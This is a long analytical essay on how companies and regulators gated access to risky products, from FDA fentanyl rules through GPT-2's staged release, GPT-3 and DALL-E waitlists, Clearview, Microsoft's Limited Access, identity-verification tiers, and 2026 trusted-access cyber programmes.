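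On 23 December 2020 the FDA approved stricter rules, which its *Questions and Answers* sets out. Doctors had to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription. The pharmacy now had to verify that tolerance before dispensing, by checking state prescription databases or its own records, or by speaking to the doctor. The rules also required every outpatient to join a registry, so that the FDA could monitor overdoses and misuse.

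The new rules were looser in one respect, because the programme's goals no longer included prescribing "only to appropriate patients". The Inspector General warned that doctors might take this as approval to prescribe for pain not caused by cancer. The FDA replied that it had only ever meant the programme to ensure that patients were opioid-tolerant, not to stop such prescribing. It added that the registry would record whether each patient's pain came from cancer.

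The stricter check was due to start in March 2021 and had only a short trial before the manufacturers stopped making all of these drugs on 30 September 2024. Prescriptions had already fallen from about 167,000 in 2010 to 40,000 in 2017. FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* states that fewer than 150 patients were still taking the drugs in September 2024 and that the agency did not ask for the withdrawal. The programme accepts no new patients, doctors or pharmacies. It remains legally binding on any company that still holds an approval, according to Pharma Now's *TIRF Manufacturers Discontinue All Products as REMS Obligations Remain Fully Active* (May 2026).

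## The first gated AI products, 2019–2022

No regulator required AI developers to restrict their first powerful models. OpenAI set its own eligibility criteria for GPT-2, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, and had dropped most of them by the end of 2022. It often said it had learned from a few users how to admit more people safely, a strategy called iterative deployment. Clearview AI and Microsoft, which both sold face recognition, ended up with stricter limits on access than they started with.

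### GPT-2: a refusal becomes a schedule

GPT-2 was a language model, a program OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in a text. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the full model, because people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 1.5 billion in the largest.

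In the announcement, OpenAI did not say what would have to happen before it released the rest. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time. MIT Technology Review reported that the company had revised its stance. By November OpenAI was calling it "our original staged release plan".

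| Date in 2019 | Version released | Main evidence or argument |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Larger versions could make deception and abuse cheaper |
| May | 355 million | Less risky than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | No public release of a full-size copy yet, but more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
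| November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the August version, with no strong evidence of misuse |

In August 2019, OpenAI reported that 72% of people in one group found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it published the results along with a larger model.

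The argument for releasing the full model was better. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions, and the average scores out of 10, from the smallest version to the largest, were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public. But a developer that compares each version only with the previous one can gradually end up releasing a model it would have refused to release all at once.

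OpenAI also published a detector that identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, and warned that this was too low to rely on alone. If 100 of 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written and the detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. In August OpenAI had said that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

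### Who got the full model early

From May, OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected partners. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, name four: Cornell, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute. The standard agreement was strict:

- partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and could not pass it on
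- they had to report on their work every four weeks
- they had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds
- their liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly limited

The partners produced evidence that OpenAI might not have gathered itself. The Middlebury team trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and showed that it could produce consistent propaganda. OpenAI monitored public forums itself and found people discussing misuse but no sign that they were building anything. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals.

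OpenAI chose the partners and could end their access on 30 days' notice. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access in a staged release. Such a board would also ease the worry that testers who publish unflattering results might lose access.

### Copies of GPT-2

While OpenAI withheld the full model, others built models of similar size. In August 2019 Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released a copy with 1.5 billion parameters, described in *OpenGPT-2*, that had similar scores on most tests. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language models did much of the work, at an estimated cost of $50,000 in cloud computing. In September the software company Salesforce published a model with 1.63 billion parameters, which *CTRL* (2019) called the largest publicly released language model to date. A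 student at the Technical University of Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at first gave only researchers access to the largest version of Grover, a rival model that writes and detects fake news. They later released it in full, saying that several other large language models were already public and they saw little harm in adding theirs. Each release therefore weakened the case for withholding the next model, much as American computer exports had helped create the foreign availability that exporters cited.

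OpenAI noted in November that others had released larger models since August, but said it was keeping to its plan. The foreign-availability argument was unusually strong because anyone could download the Brown students' copy and test it. OpenAI was also giving GPT-2 away, so sales probably don't explain the loosening.

### GPT-3: from approved products to open sign-up

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, on 11 June 2020. Customers used the model through an application programming interface (API), which let their software send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. OpenAI (2020) said the API would help pay for its research, make the technology available to firms that could not run such a large model, and let OpenAI cut off anyone who misused it.

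Customers first had to be admitted to a private beta, a trial for approved users. OpenAI then reviewed each product before launch, considering whether the use was one it supported, how risky and open-ended the product was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the end users were. A product that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt was especially easy to misuse. A developer could make it safer by limiting topics and length or by having a person check the output.

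OpenAI said from the start that it would broaden access as it learned more. It loosened the gate in three steps:

- 18 November 2021: any developer in a supported country could sign up and experiment without joining a waitlist, but products still needed review
- 25 October 2022: developers could launch a product as soon as they had submitted it for review, provided it followed the rules
- 9 November 2022: developers no longer had to register their products at all

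OpenAI (2021) said that progress with safeguards had allowed it to end the waitlist. It listed models that followed instructions better, a way to get more truthful answers, and a free filter that developers could use to catch harmful content. It gave no figures for how much misuse these safeguards had prevented. It also published more detailed content rules, which banned adult material because its systems could not reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones.

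Outside researchers had meanwhile found reasons for caution. VentureBeat cited work at Middlebury on GPT-3's ability to write radicalising text, and a Georgetown University group that had used the model to produce disinformation. The new safeguards may well have reduced these risks, but readers could not check this from OpenAI's announcement.

Competition had also increased. In August 2021, AI21 Labs launched Jurassic-1, a model that anyone could sign up to try, and advertised this open access as a contrast with GPT-3. The newsletter Import AI (2021) judged the two models somewhat similar on AI21's own tests, and noted that AI21 used an automated form and appeared to have no waitlist. OpenAI dropped its waitlist three months after AI21's launch, and soon after Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, launched its own service for selling GPT-3 to businesses. The timing is consistent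 with commercial pressure, but OpenAI had promised wider access before AI21 had a product, and no public record shows why it dropped the waitlist when it did.

OpenAI's announcement said the company could review products before they went live. But IT Pro wrote in *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* that it was unclear whether OpenAI would still check each project, and the company did not answer IT Pro's question about this before publication.

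### Two lines in a changelog

OpenAI explained the changes to product review in far less detail, giving each a short entry in the list of past revisions in its *Usage policies* (2026). It wrote in the October entry that developers "no longer need to wait for approval", and in the November entry that automated and manual monitoring would replace registration. It did not refer to any test or misuse figures in either entry.

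*Best practices for deploying language models* (June 2022), a joint statement by OpenAI, AI21 and the Canadian developer Cohere, listed "application approval prior to production access" among the measures a company might use to enforce its rules. Less than five months later, OpenAI stopped requiring approval before launch. This did not break a promise, because the statement said only that enforcement "may include" such approval and that the advice would change over time.

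There was a reasonable case for monitoring because it covers what users do with a product, which reviewers can't see from a developer's plans. But review can stop a dangerous product before anyone uses it, while monitoring can't act until misuse has begun. A company confident in its monitoring could still have kept review for the riskiest products.

Review was also slow. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer recalled long delays under the old system. Another liked the new process's speed but worried about spending months on a product and then learning they had misunderstood the rules. OpenAI's registration form let developers launch immediately if they also sent an identifier for each end user, which would have made it easier to trace misuse to one person.

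Three weeks after ending registration, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Winters noted in *The Playground is Open* (2022) that the general public could now type a prompt and get a reply from the underlying model. In 2020 OpenAI had considered that kind of open-ended product especially prone to misuse. It now had better models and more experience, which may have been good reasons to change its mind, but the changelog does not give its reasons.

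OpenAI later added identity checks for some API customers and partly restored approval before launch. Since 20 November 2026, it has required prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, and for national security and law enforcement uses.

### DALL-E 2 and realistic faces

DALL-E 2 makes images from written descriptions. OpenAI opened it to outsiders in April 2022 with a preview for 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. OpenAI (2022) dates the later stages:

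- May: 1,000 new users a week
- July: a paid beta, with invitations for a million people on the waitlist
- September: open sign-up, with more than 1.5 million users making over 2 million images a day

In November 2022, OpenAI let developers build DALL·E into their own products. By then it had more than 3 million users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

Removing a waitlist lowers the threshold for access only if someone was screening the people on it. The first 200 DALL-E users had to be "trusted", but OpenAI published no comparable test for the million people it invited in July. The threshold had therefore probably fallen well before OpenAI removed the waitlist in September, and from then on DALL-E's main protections were its filters and rules about images. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) said that real-world use had helped the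 company make the filters better at rejecting sexual and violent requests.

OpenAI changed its rule on faces in stages. In June 2022 it began to allow realistic images of people who did not exist. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) said on 20 July that the system rejected uploaded photographs containing realistic faces, to prevent deceptive images. On 19 September, OpenAI emailed users to say that they could upload and edit photographs of real people.

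Gizmodo (2022) quoted the email, in which OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. The first was that users wanted the feature. Some missed trying out hairstyles on themselves, and a reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL-E to show patients possible results. The second was that OpenAI said it had built new ways to detect and respond to misuse. Users still needed consent from anyone in a photograph, but the system couldn't tell from the picture whether they had it. Because OpenAI announced the change and pointed to better safeguards, the change would not count as erosion if the safeguards worked as described, but the email gave no error rates.

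OpenAI also had a new competitor in image generation, Stability AI, which first offered its model Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights (the files needed to run it) later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch. People who had the files could run the model without OpenAI's filters or its rule on consent. Gizmodo contrasted OpenAI's caution with the deepfake pornography that people were already making with less restricted tools such as Stable Diffusion. The availability of these tools weakened the case for OpenAI's ban, although DALL-E's ease of use could still have attracted people who would not have installed another model.

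### Did the evidence come first?

OpenAI made its fullest case for iterative deployment in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022). The company said it started with few users, tried new uses on a small scale, watched for trouble and widened access as it learned. Laboratory research alone would have missed much of what it found. OpenAI had expected political disinformation to be a major problem, but it also met spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies.

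One OpenAI experiment shows how direct evidence about a safeguard can justify loosening it. The company had capped the length of GPT-3's output because past influence campaigns had used long articles. Before allowing longer text more widely, it let a small number of customers generate it and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. OpenAI concluded that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger.

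Ending the waitlist was the biggest change to GPT-3 access, but the general evidence on misuse came too late for outsiders to judge the decision at the time. Fifteen weeks after the waitlist ended, OpenAI wrote that it had made the change after gaining confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

| Gate opened | Evidence already public | Evidence published with the change or later |
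|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2, November 2019 | A detailed report three months earlier | An updated report and the partners' new results |
| GPT-3 waitlist, November 2021 | Outside studies of possible misuse | A list of safeguards, then the misuse findings in March 2022 |
| GPT-3 product review, October–November 2022 | The March 2022 findings, which did not compare review with monitoring | Two changelog entries |
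| DALL-E face uploads, September 2022 | A July summary of its filters | An email saying that the filters had improved |

Of the four decisions, the release of GPT-2 was handled best. OpenAI published a report in August 2019, named its partners, and said that the partners' findings or signs of misuse could still change its plan to release the full model. Critics had about three months to object before the full release. The decision was also the least reversible of the four, because OpenAI could not recall a model that people had downloaded.

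Even the March 2022 findings made it hard to estimate how common misuse was. OpenAI said it had stopped "hundreds of actors" from misusing GPT-3 and had tens of thousands of developers on its platform. If all those actors were developers, they could have been anywhere from a fraction of one per cent to several per cent of the total. Some may have been users of a developer's product, and OpenAI could not count the people it had failed to catch. It said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

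A low rate of misuse among people who passed a strict check is also weak evidence of how those who would fail it would behave, because people who pass are likely to behave better. A developer can reduce this problem by admitting a small random sample of applicants who would normally fail, watching them closely, and publishing the results before it changes the rule for everyone. OpenAI did something similar when it piloted a looser limit on output length, but with customers it had already approved.

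### Clearview AI's police-only claim

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites so that customers could identify a stranger from a picture. In early 2020 its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the product was strictly for law enforcement.

In February 2020 BuzzFeed News reported, from a leaked client list, that people at more than 2,200 organisations had Clearview AI accounts, though some had used only free trials. The organisations included Macy's, Walmart and the National Basketball Association. In March the *New York Times* reported that investors and friends of the company had been using the app privately. One of them, the billionaire John Catsimatidis, had used it to identify his daughter's date.

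Outsiders learned from a leak that Clearview had not applied its published criterion, though the criterion itself had not loosened. The company then tightened its rules under legal pressure. In May 2020, while fighting a lawsuit in Illinois, it told the court that it was cancelling the accounts of all customers outside government. The American Civil Liberties Union sued later that month under an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting face scans.

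Clearview's settlement of May 2022 made much of its police-only claim legally binding, so the company could no longer restore private access to its database of faces just by changing its own policy. It accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private businesses and individuals access to the database. It also agreed to deny access to Illinois's state and local police for five years and to stop giving individual officers free trials without their employers' knowledge. It could still sell access to other police forces and federal agencies, and could sell companies its face-matching software without the database.

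### Microsoft's Limited Access policy

Microsoft moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI and restricted services it was already selling. From 21 June 2022, new customers had to apply before using its tools for identifying faces, and existing customers had a year to get approval. Microsoft based approval on who the customer was and whether the proposed use was on its approved list. Simple functions, such as finding a face in a picture to blur it, stayed open to everyone.

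The company also withdrew features that claimed to infer a person's emotions, gender or age, citing privacy and the lack of scientific agreement on what an emotion is. It had already restricted Custom Neural Voice, which creates a synthetic copy of someone's voice. Customers needed approval for their intended use and a recording in which the speaker consented. This checked consent more directly than DALL-E's rule on faces, which only required users to confirm that they had permission.

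The strictest criterion concerned American police. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, Microsoft said that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights. The Limited Access terms also barred other customers from using the service on a police department's behalf, which ruled out access through resellers. Because lifting the ban depended on legislation, Microsoft would find it hard to end the ban quietly by citing better filters or customer demand.

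In May 2024 Microsoft extended the rule to the service through which it sells OpenAI's models. The first version of the new terms appeared to ban US police from the service entirely. After journalists reported this, Microsoft said that the wording was a mistake and that the ban covered only face recognition.

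## Identity checks, spending tiers and policy edits, 2023–2025

In late 2022, OpenAI stopped reviewing customers' products before launch, so it needed another way to decide which API customers to trust with its strongest models. Reading customers' plans is slow, so OpenAI and other sellers turned to facts that software can check quickly, such as payment history or a passport. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft also changed some written rules with little notice, while OpenAI kept its voice-cloning tool closed to most customers who wanted it.

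### Cheap evidence about a customer

A seller would like to know what a customer intends to do with a model. The usual substitutes establish something else.

| Proxy | What it establishes | How a malicious customer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | The customer has been around for a while | Wait, or buy or steal an old account |
| Amount spent | The customer can pay, and earlier payments cleared | Spend the money on ordinary work first |
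| Business registration | A legal entity exists | Register a shell company |
| Government ID checked by a contractor | A real person is linked to the account | Pay someone else to show their ID |

OpenAI's usage tiers mainly limit how many requests a customer can send. To reach Tier 5, the highest, a customer had to pay OpenAI $1,000 in total and wait 30 days after the first payment. OpenAI sometimes also used the tiers to decide who could use a model. When it launched the reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, it at first offered API access only to Tier 5 customers.

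### Verification or a trust group

In April 2025 OpenAI added an identity check called Verified Organization, which unlocked its more advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that someone at the organisation had to show a government ID from a supported country. A contractor, Persona, checked the document, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. The check would also make it harder for rivals to train models on OpenAI's outputs, so commercial interest may have favoured this tightening.

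Some organisations could use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models without passing verification. In a forum thread, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, OpenAI staff explained that the models were also open to organisations in "specific trust groups". These were mostly Tier 4 and Tier 5 customers who also met requirements such as "account maturity" and "billing signal quality". Staff could make manual exceptions in rare cases.

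High spending did not guarantee admission. The customer who started the thread was in Tier 5 and still had to verify, using a link that didn't work. Staff said an organisation with a valid ID could still fail if it had tripped an "integrity flag", but did not say what would trip one. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, Mike L (2025) described passing Persona's check on 8 August 2025 and then being refused by OpenAI without a reason or a second attempt. Another customer, ryanlldridge, had submitted a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical ID and could not try again.

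One customer in the o3 thread had agreed to share data with OpenAI in return for free use of models including o3. They complained that OpenAI had not mentioned verification when they signed up and was still collecting their data while denying them the models. OpenAI staff apologised for the effort involved and said OpenAI had approved the customer's organisation on 11 August.

These reports come from customers, and people who verified without trouble had little reason to post. But the reports were visible to OpenAI. The forum listed five related threads below one complaint, *Organization could not be verified* (dalisoft, 2025), and by mid-October 2025 those threads had a total of 170 replies and about 16,600 views. OpenAI published no comparable count of the misusers that the check had kept out.

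OpenAI kept the check. By October 2026, its *API Organization Verification* page described two kinds, and a product might require either or both. The business check can compare an applicant with registration or tax records and ask what the organisation does or how it intends to use OpenAI. The identity check now limits each person to one account or organisation, and the page does not mention the 90-day interval. Nobody can manually override a result, and OpenAI will not give further details of a decision. The written criteria have therefore become stricter since 2025. The page shows when it was last updated but not what changed, so a customer could learn of these revisions only by comparing copies.

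### What spending reveals about intent

A payment history is some evidence of good faith. People who use stolen cards tend to have payments reversed, and a customer who has built a business on an API has something to lose if the seller cuts them off. Having to wait 30 days to replace each banned account would also slow a spammer.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much less often malicious customers reach the spending level than legitimate ones. Suppose 10,000 organisations want access and 10 are malicious, a rate of 1 in 1,000. If 10% of the legitimate organisations and 5% of the malicious ones have spent $1,000, a spending requirement at that level admits 999 legitimate organisations and, on average, half a malicious one. This halves the rate among admitted customers to about 1 in 2,000, but excludes nearly 9,000 legitimate organisations. If malicious organisations are just as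 likely to spend the money, perhaps because a government funds them, the requirement doesn't reduce the rate.

The $1,000 also pays for usage, not a separate fee, so an attacker can spend it on translation or ordinary programming and lose nothing. A spending test therefore does little to stop the well-funded attackers a developer of dangerous capabilities has most reason to fear, though it is a serious obstacle for a student or a small charity.

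Spending also measures how much the seller would lose by refusing a customer, and a larger loss raises the risk cutoff derived earlier. If a seller waives a check for its biggest accounts, outsiders can't tell whether it did so because those accounts were safer or because they were worth more. Suspension rates for each tier, adjusted for how closely the seller watched each one, would help separate these explanations. OpenAI's refusal of some Tier 5 customers is evidence that revenue was not the only consideration.

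### How the Azure form disappeared

Microsoft began selling OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, in November 2021, to carefully chosen customers. *Azure OpenAI Service helps customers accelerate innovation with large AI models* describes how Microsoft required applicants to show well-defined use cases and follow its principles for responsible AI. CarMax, a used-car dealer, met the criteria partly by having people check the model's text before publishing it.

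In January 2023 Microsoft declared Azure OpenAI Service generally available, but this only meant that more businesses could apply for access. Developers still had to describe their intended use first, according to Microsoft's *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service*. Microsoft's mid-2024 training page, *Describe Azure OpenAI's access and responsible AI policies*, set out two applications, one to experiment and another to put a product into use.

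The requirement then ended for most models, and customers had to work this out for themselves. On 20 July 2024, Shitrit (2024) reported in *Azure OpenAI registration forms are closed or not working* that one link to the form was broken and another led to a notice that the form had closed. A Microsoft employee replied the next day with a link to apply. On 24 September, another customer, Jozef Kučerík, wrote in the thread that the form was still closed, but that Microsoft's documentation now described all Azure customers as eligible. Kučerík asked whether this meant no form was necessary, and nobody answered.

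Five months later, Efff dd (2025) asked in *OpenAI per Subscription* whether the form was gone, and a volunteer moderator confirmed that it was. According to that month's version of Microsoft's *What is Azure OpenAI Service?*, only some models and features required registration.

Microsoft's public change log, *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, recorded new prices, new regions and a redesigned website between May 2024 and February 2025, but had no entry for the end of general registration. Microsoft ended general registration before 24 September 2024, possibly before 20 July. The only notice appears to have been the reworded documentation, and the form may have closed before Microsoft changed that wording. The change was therefore probably unannounced, though Microsoft may have announced it elsewhere.

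Microsoft did not update its other pages to show that access to Azure OpenAI had opened. In July 2025, one page still listed it among the services that required a form. In December 2026, the product page still described it as "currently available with limited access", the same wording as in an April 2024 copy.

Microsoft had reasonable grounds for dropping the form. Anyone in a supported country could already get many of the same models directly from OpenAI, so a refusal by Microsoft prevented little. The product page also listed "capacity" alongside responsible use as a criterion for approval, so the form had partly served to ration scarce computers, a need that would shrink as Microsoft built more. Microsoft still required approval for customers who wanted to weaken its content filters or abuse monitoring. But it published no findings from three years of applications, such as how many it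 had refused or why, so it's impossible to tell from the public record whether use-case review had been stopping anything.

Microsoft soon brought the form back for particular models. It required registration for o1-preview from September 2024. For a model that could operate a computer, released in March 2025, even customers with access to other restricted models had to apply again. GPT-5 required registration in August 2025, but Microsoft (2025) waived this for customers who already had o3, and the smaller versions did not require it. The change log listed each of these requirements. A later copy of the log from Microsoft, with entries up to May 2026, shows no end to the GPT-5 requirement, so a customer who checked only the log could again miss the removal of a requirement.

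Two groups faced stricter terms. In September 2025, Microsoft's *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud* still required US government customers to register every use. Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* reported that in October 2024 Microsoft, citing local regulations, ended access for individuals in mainland China and kept it for companies.

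### Voice cloning and Google's trusted testers

OpenAI's Voice Engine can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company began developing it in late 2022 and previewed it on 29 March 2024, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. Only a small group of trusted partners could create custom voices, and they had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI said it would use the trial to decide whether and how to release the tool more widely, and set no date. More than a year later, BGR reported that access was still limited to a short list of partners.

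The foreign-availability argument was strong here because ElevenLabs, a rival, had sold voice cloning to the public since 2023. OpenAI still kept its own tool closed, which is evidence that a competitor's product doesn't always force a company to loosen its restrictions. It may have helped that OpenAI could sell the safer part of the technology to developers who wanted text read aloud but didn't need to clone a voice. In November 2023 it had released an API with six preset voices, which it made from recordings by professional actors, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*.

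Google has used "trusted tester" for several arrangements. In February 2023 it gave its chatbot Bard to trusted testers, mostly to find faults before launch, and by May it had opened Bard to the public in most countries without a waitlist. In December 2024 it gave trusted testers Project Mariner, an agent that operates a web browser. At its developer conference the following May, it offered Mariner to US subscribers to its Ultra plan, which cost $249.99 a month. This changed the eligibility criterion from being chosen by Google to paying for a subscription.

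Google was slower to open AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, including in biology. In February 2025 it invited research organisations to apply through a trusted-tester programme. Google did not explain in the announcement what would make an organisation trusted, so outsiders had no written standard against which to compare later decisions. In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was extending access to scientists at all 17 US Department of Energy national laboratories, a defined group of institutions with their own security rules. This was a much smaller step than offering the system to anyone with a subscription.

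### The missing words "military and warfare"

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI published a rewritten usage policy that no longer listed "military and warfare" among its forbidden uses. The company still prohibited customers from using its services to harm themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons.

The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the deletion two days later. According to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, the change had gone mostly unnoticed until then. A journalist had to compare the versions of the policy. Outside trackers of policy pages now do some of this work.

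OpenAI gave two explanations. Its spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted general rules that were easy to remember and follow. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* noted that Felix declined to say whether the ban on causing harm covered all military use. The company later told reporters that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools for open-source software. In a statement quoted by Army Technology, it said the old wording had left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

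The second explanation is more informative because in it OpenAI concedes that the edit affected what customers could do. It is also plausible, since a ban on anything "military" could cover a tool that protects hospitals' software. But OpenAI could have written an exception for defensive work and kept the rest of the ban.

OpenAI announced that it had revised the policy but did not mention the military on the new page or in the change log. It described the policy on the page as "more readable", and in the log entry for 10 January it cited clarity and guidance for particular services. Customers could sign up for notices of future updates, but a notice with the same description would have been little help in identifying a change to the rules on military use.

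The edit changed the permitted uses and did not relax any check on users. It doesn't show that OpenAI accepted a customer it would previously have refused, especially since the DARPA work had started under the old policy. Its effect on eligibility was indirect, because a defence contractor could now honestly state a purpose that the old rule would have disqualified. Palazzolo pointed out that the narrower ban could open a lucrative market, and in June 2025 OpenAI won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. This sequence is consistent with commercial pressure, but a contract awarded 17 months after the edit is weak evidence of why OpenAI deleted the two words.

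OpenAI has since given better notice of policy changes. A copy of its policy printed on 3 October 2025 contained a change-log entry dated 29 October, which suggests OpenAI published the new rules almost four weeks before they applied. Before the changes of 20 November 2026 took effect, OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies* summarised them and mentioned approval requirements for national security and law enforcement.

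### Permission to loosen, written in advance

Some companies have published the conditions under which they might weaken their safeguards. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it handles models capable of severe harm. The new version covers the case in which a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI may then reduce its own requirements for that kind of capability if it:

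- rigorously confirms that the rival has done so
- judges that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

This makes the foreign-availability argument a standing rule. In one respect it is stricter than the procedure Congress imposed on computer exports in 1997, which required the president to report on the risk but not to reach any particular finding. But OpenAI makes the judgements itself and set no waiting period, while Congress required one and had its own auditor.

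The last condition permits large reductions in safeguards. If a rival's protection rates 2 out of 10 and OpenAI's rates 8, OpenAI could go down to 3 and still be more protective. The main limit is therefore the condition about overall risk, but a company can satisfy it repeatedly with small reductions that add up to a large one. OpenAI did not publicly invoke the clause in 2025.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 already had a similar provision. It allowed the company to lower required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped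 while others continued.

Anthropic's exemptions for vetted users relax a safeguard for one customer and leave it in place for everyone else. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new safety classifiers that blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because some legitimate biology looks similar to weapons work, the company allowed exemptions for vetted customers with dual-use scientific needs. Its scaling policy required it to set criteria for these trusted users and to show that other controls, such as vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and an incident response plan, gave equivalent assurance.

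Even with the exemptions, access was more restricted overall than before, because Anthropic's earlier models had not had these classifiers. An exempt vaccine laboratory had roughly the freedom that every customer had had a month earlier, but was now vetted and monitored. Anthropic published the general conditions but not the number of exempt customers or the evidence each had supplied.

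## OpenAI's cyber and life-science programmes, 2026

Like Anthropic's exemptions for biologists, the two programmes OpenAI set up in 2026 relax safeguards for vetted customers. One covers cybersecurity and the other life-science research. OpenAI widened both within months, announced the main steps, and added security conditions to the cyber programme as it grew. But it published much more about what its models could do than about how approved customers had used them.

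### From an identity check to two tiers

OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. Its most capable model for cyber work at the time was GPT-5.3-Codex, which could work on its own for hours or days. OpenAI used classifiers to detect suspicious requests and warned that they might interfere with legitimate security work while it adjusted them. Individuals could avoid some of this interference by passing an automated identity check, and companies could request access for their teams. Researchers and teams who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only tier.

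OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives two reasons for the programme. The first is the problem noted earlier, that defenders and attackers can make identical requests. The second is that other developers would soon make many cyber-capable models widely available, including some that anyone could download. The second reason is a foreign-availability argument based on a forecast, like the one about Itanium servers in 2002. OpenAI named no rival models.

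The table shows how the criteria changed over the rest of the year.

| Date in 2026 | Who could apply | What OpenAI checked | What it relaxed | Security it required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Individuals and companies, plus an invitation-only tier | Individuals' identity, companies' requests | Some blocks on dual-use cyber requests | No special login announced |
| 14 April | As before, plus higher tiers for vetted security firms, organisations and researchers | Further proof of being a defender, for the higher tiers | More refusals, through GPT-5.4-Cyber | Possible limits for customers whose requests OpenAI does not store |
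| 7 May | As before, with GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure | Stronger verification for GPT-5.5-Cyber | Refusals to help test exploits on live systems | Phishing-resistant login from 1 June for the most permissive models |
| 10 August | Individuals and organisations | Identity, approved use and legal attestations, with separate approval for Red | Blue: the outer filters on GPT-5.6 Sol. Red: most refusals as well, through GPT-5.6-Cyber | Hardware keys for individuals from 1 September |
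| Late November | Blue: adults on a paid plan, organisations and governments. Red: organisations, with some individual exceptions | As in August, plus separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Blue: refusals on older models. Red: refusals on newer models too | Hardware keys for individuals, after a deadline of 1 October |

In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Some partners had complained that earlier models refused dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

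In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" for access, such as identity checks, which it would automate over time. The lowest tier fits that description well, but customers seeking GPT-5.4-Cyber could only express interest and wait for OpenAI to decide. OpenAI later listed an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem among its considerations, which identity checks cannot measure.

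The first participants were mostly large. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organisations that had signed up, eight of them banks or investment firms. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testing bodies in the United States and Britain to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

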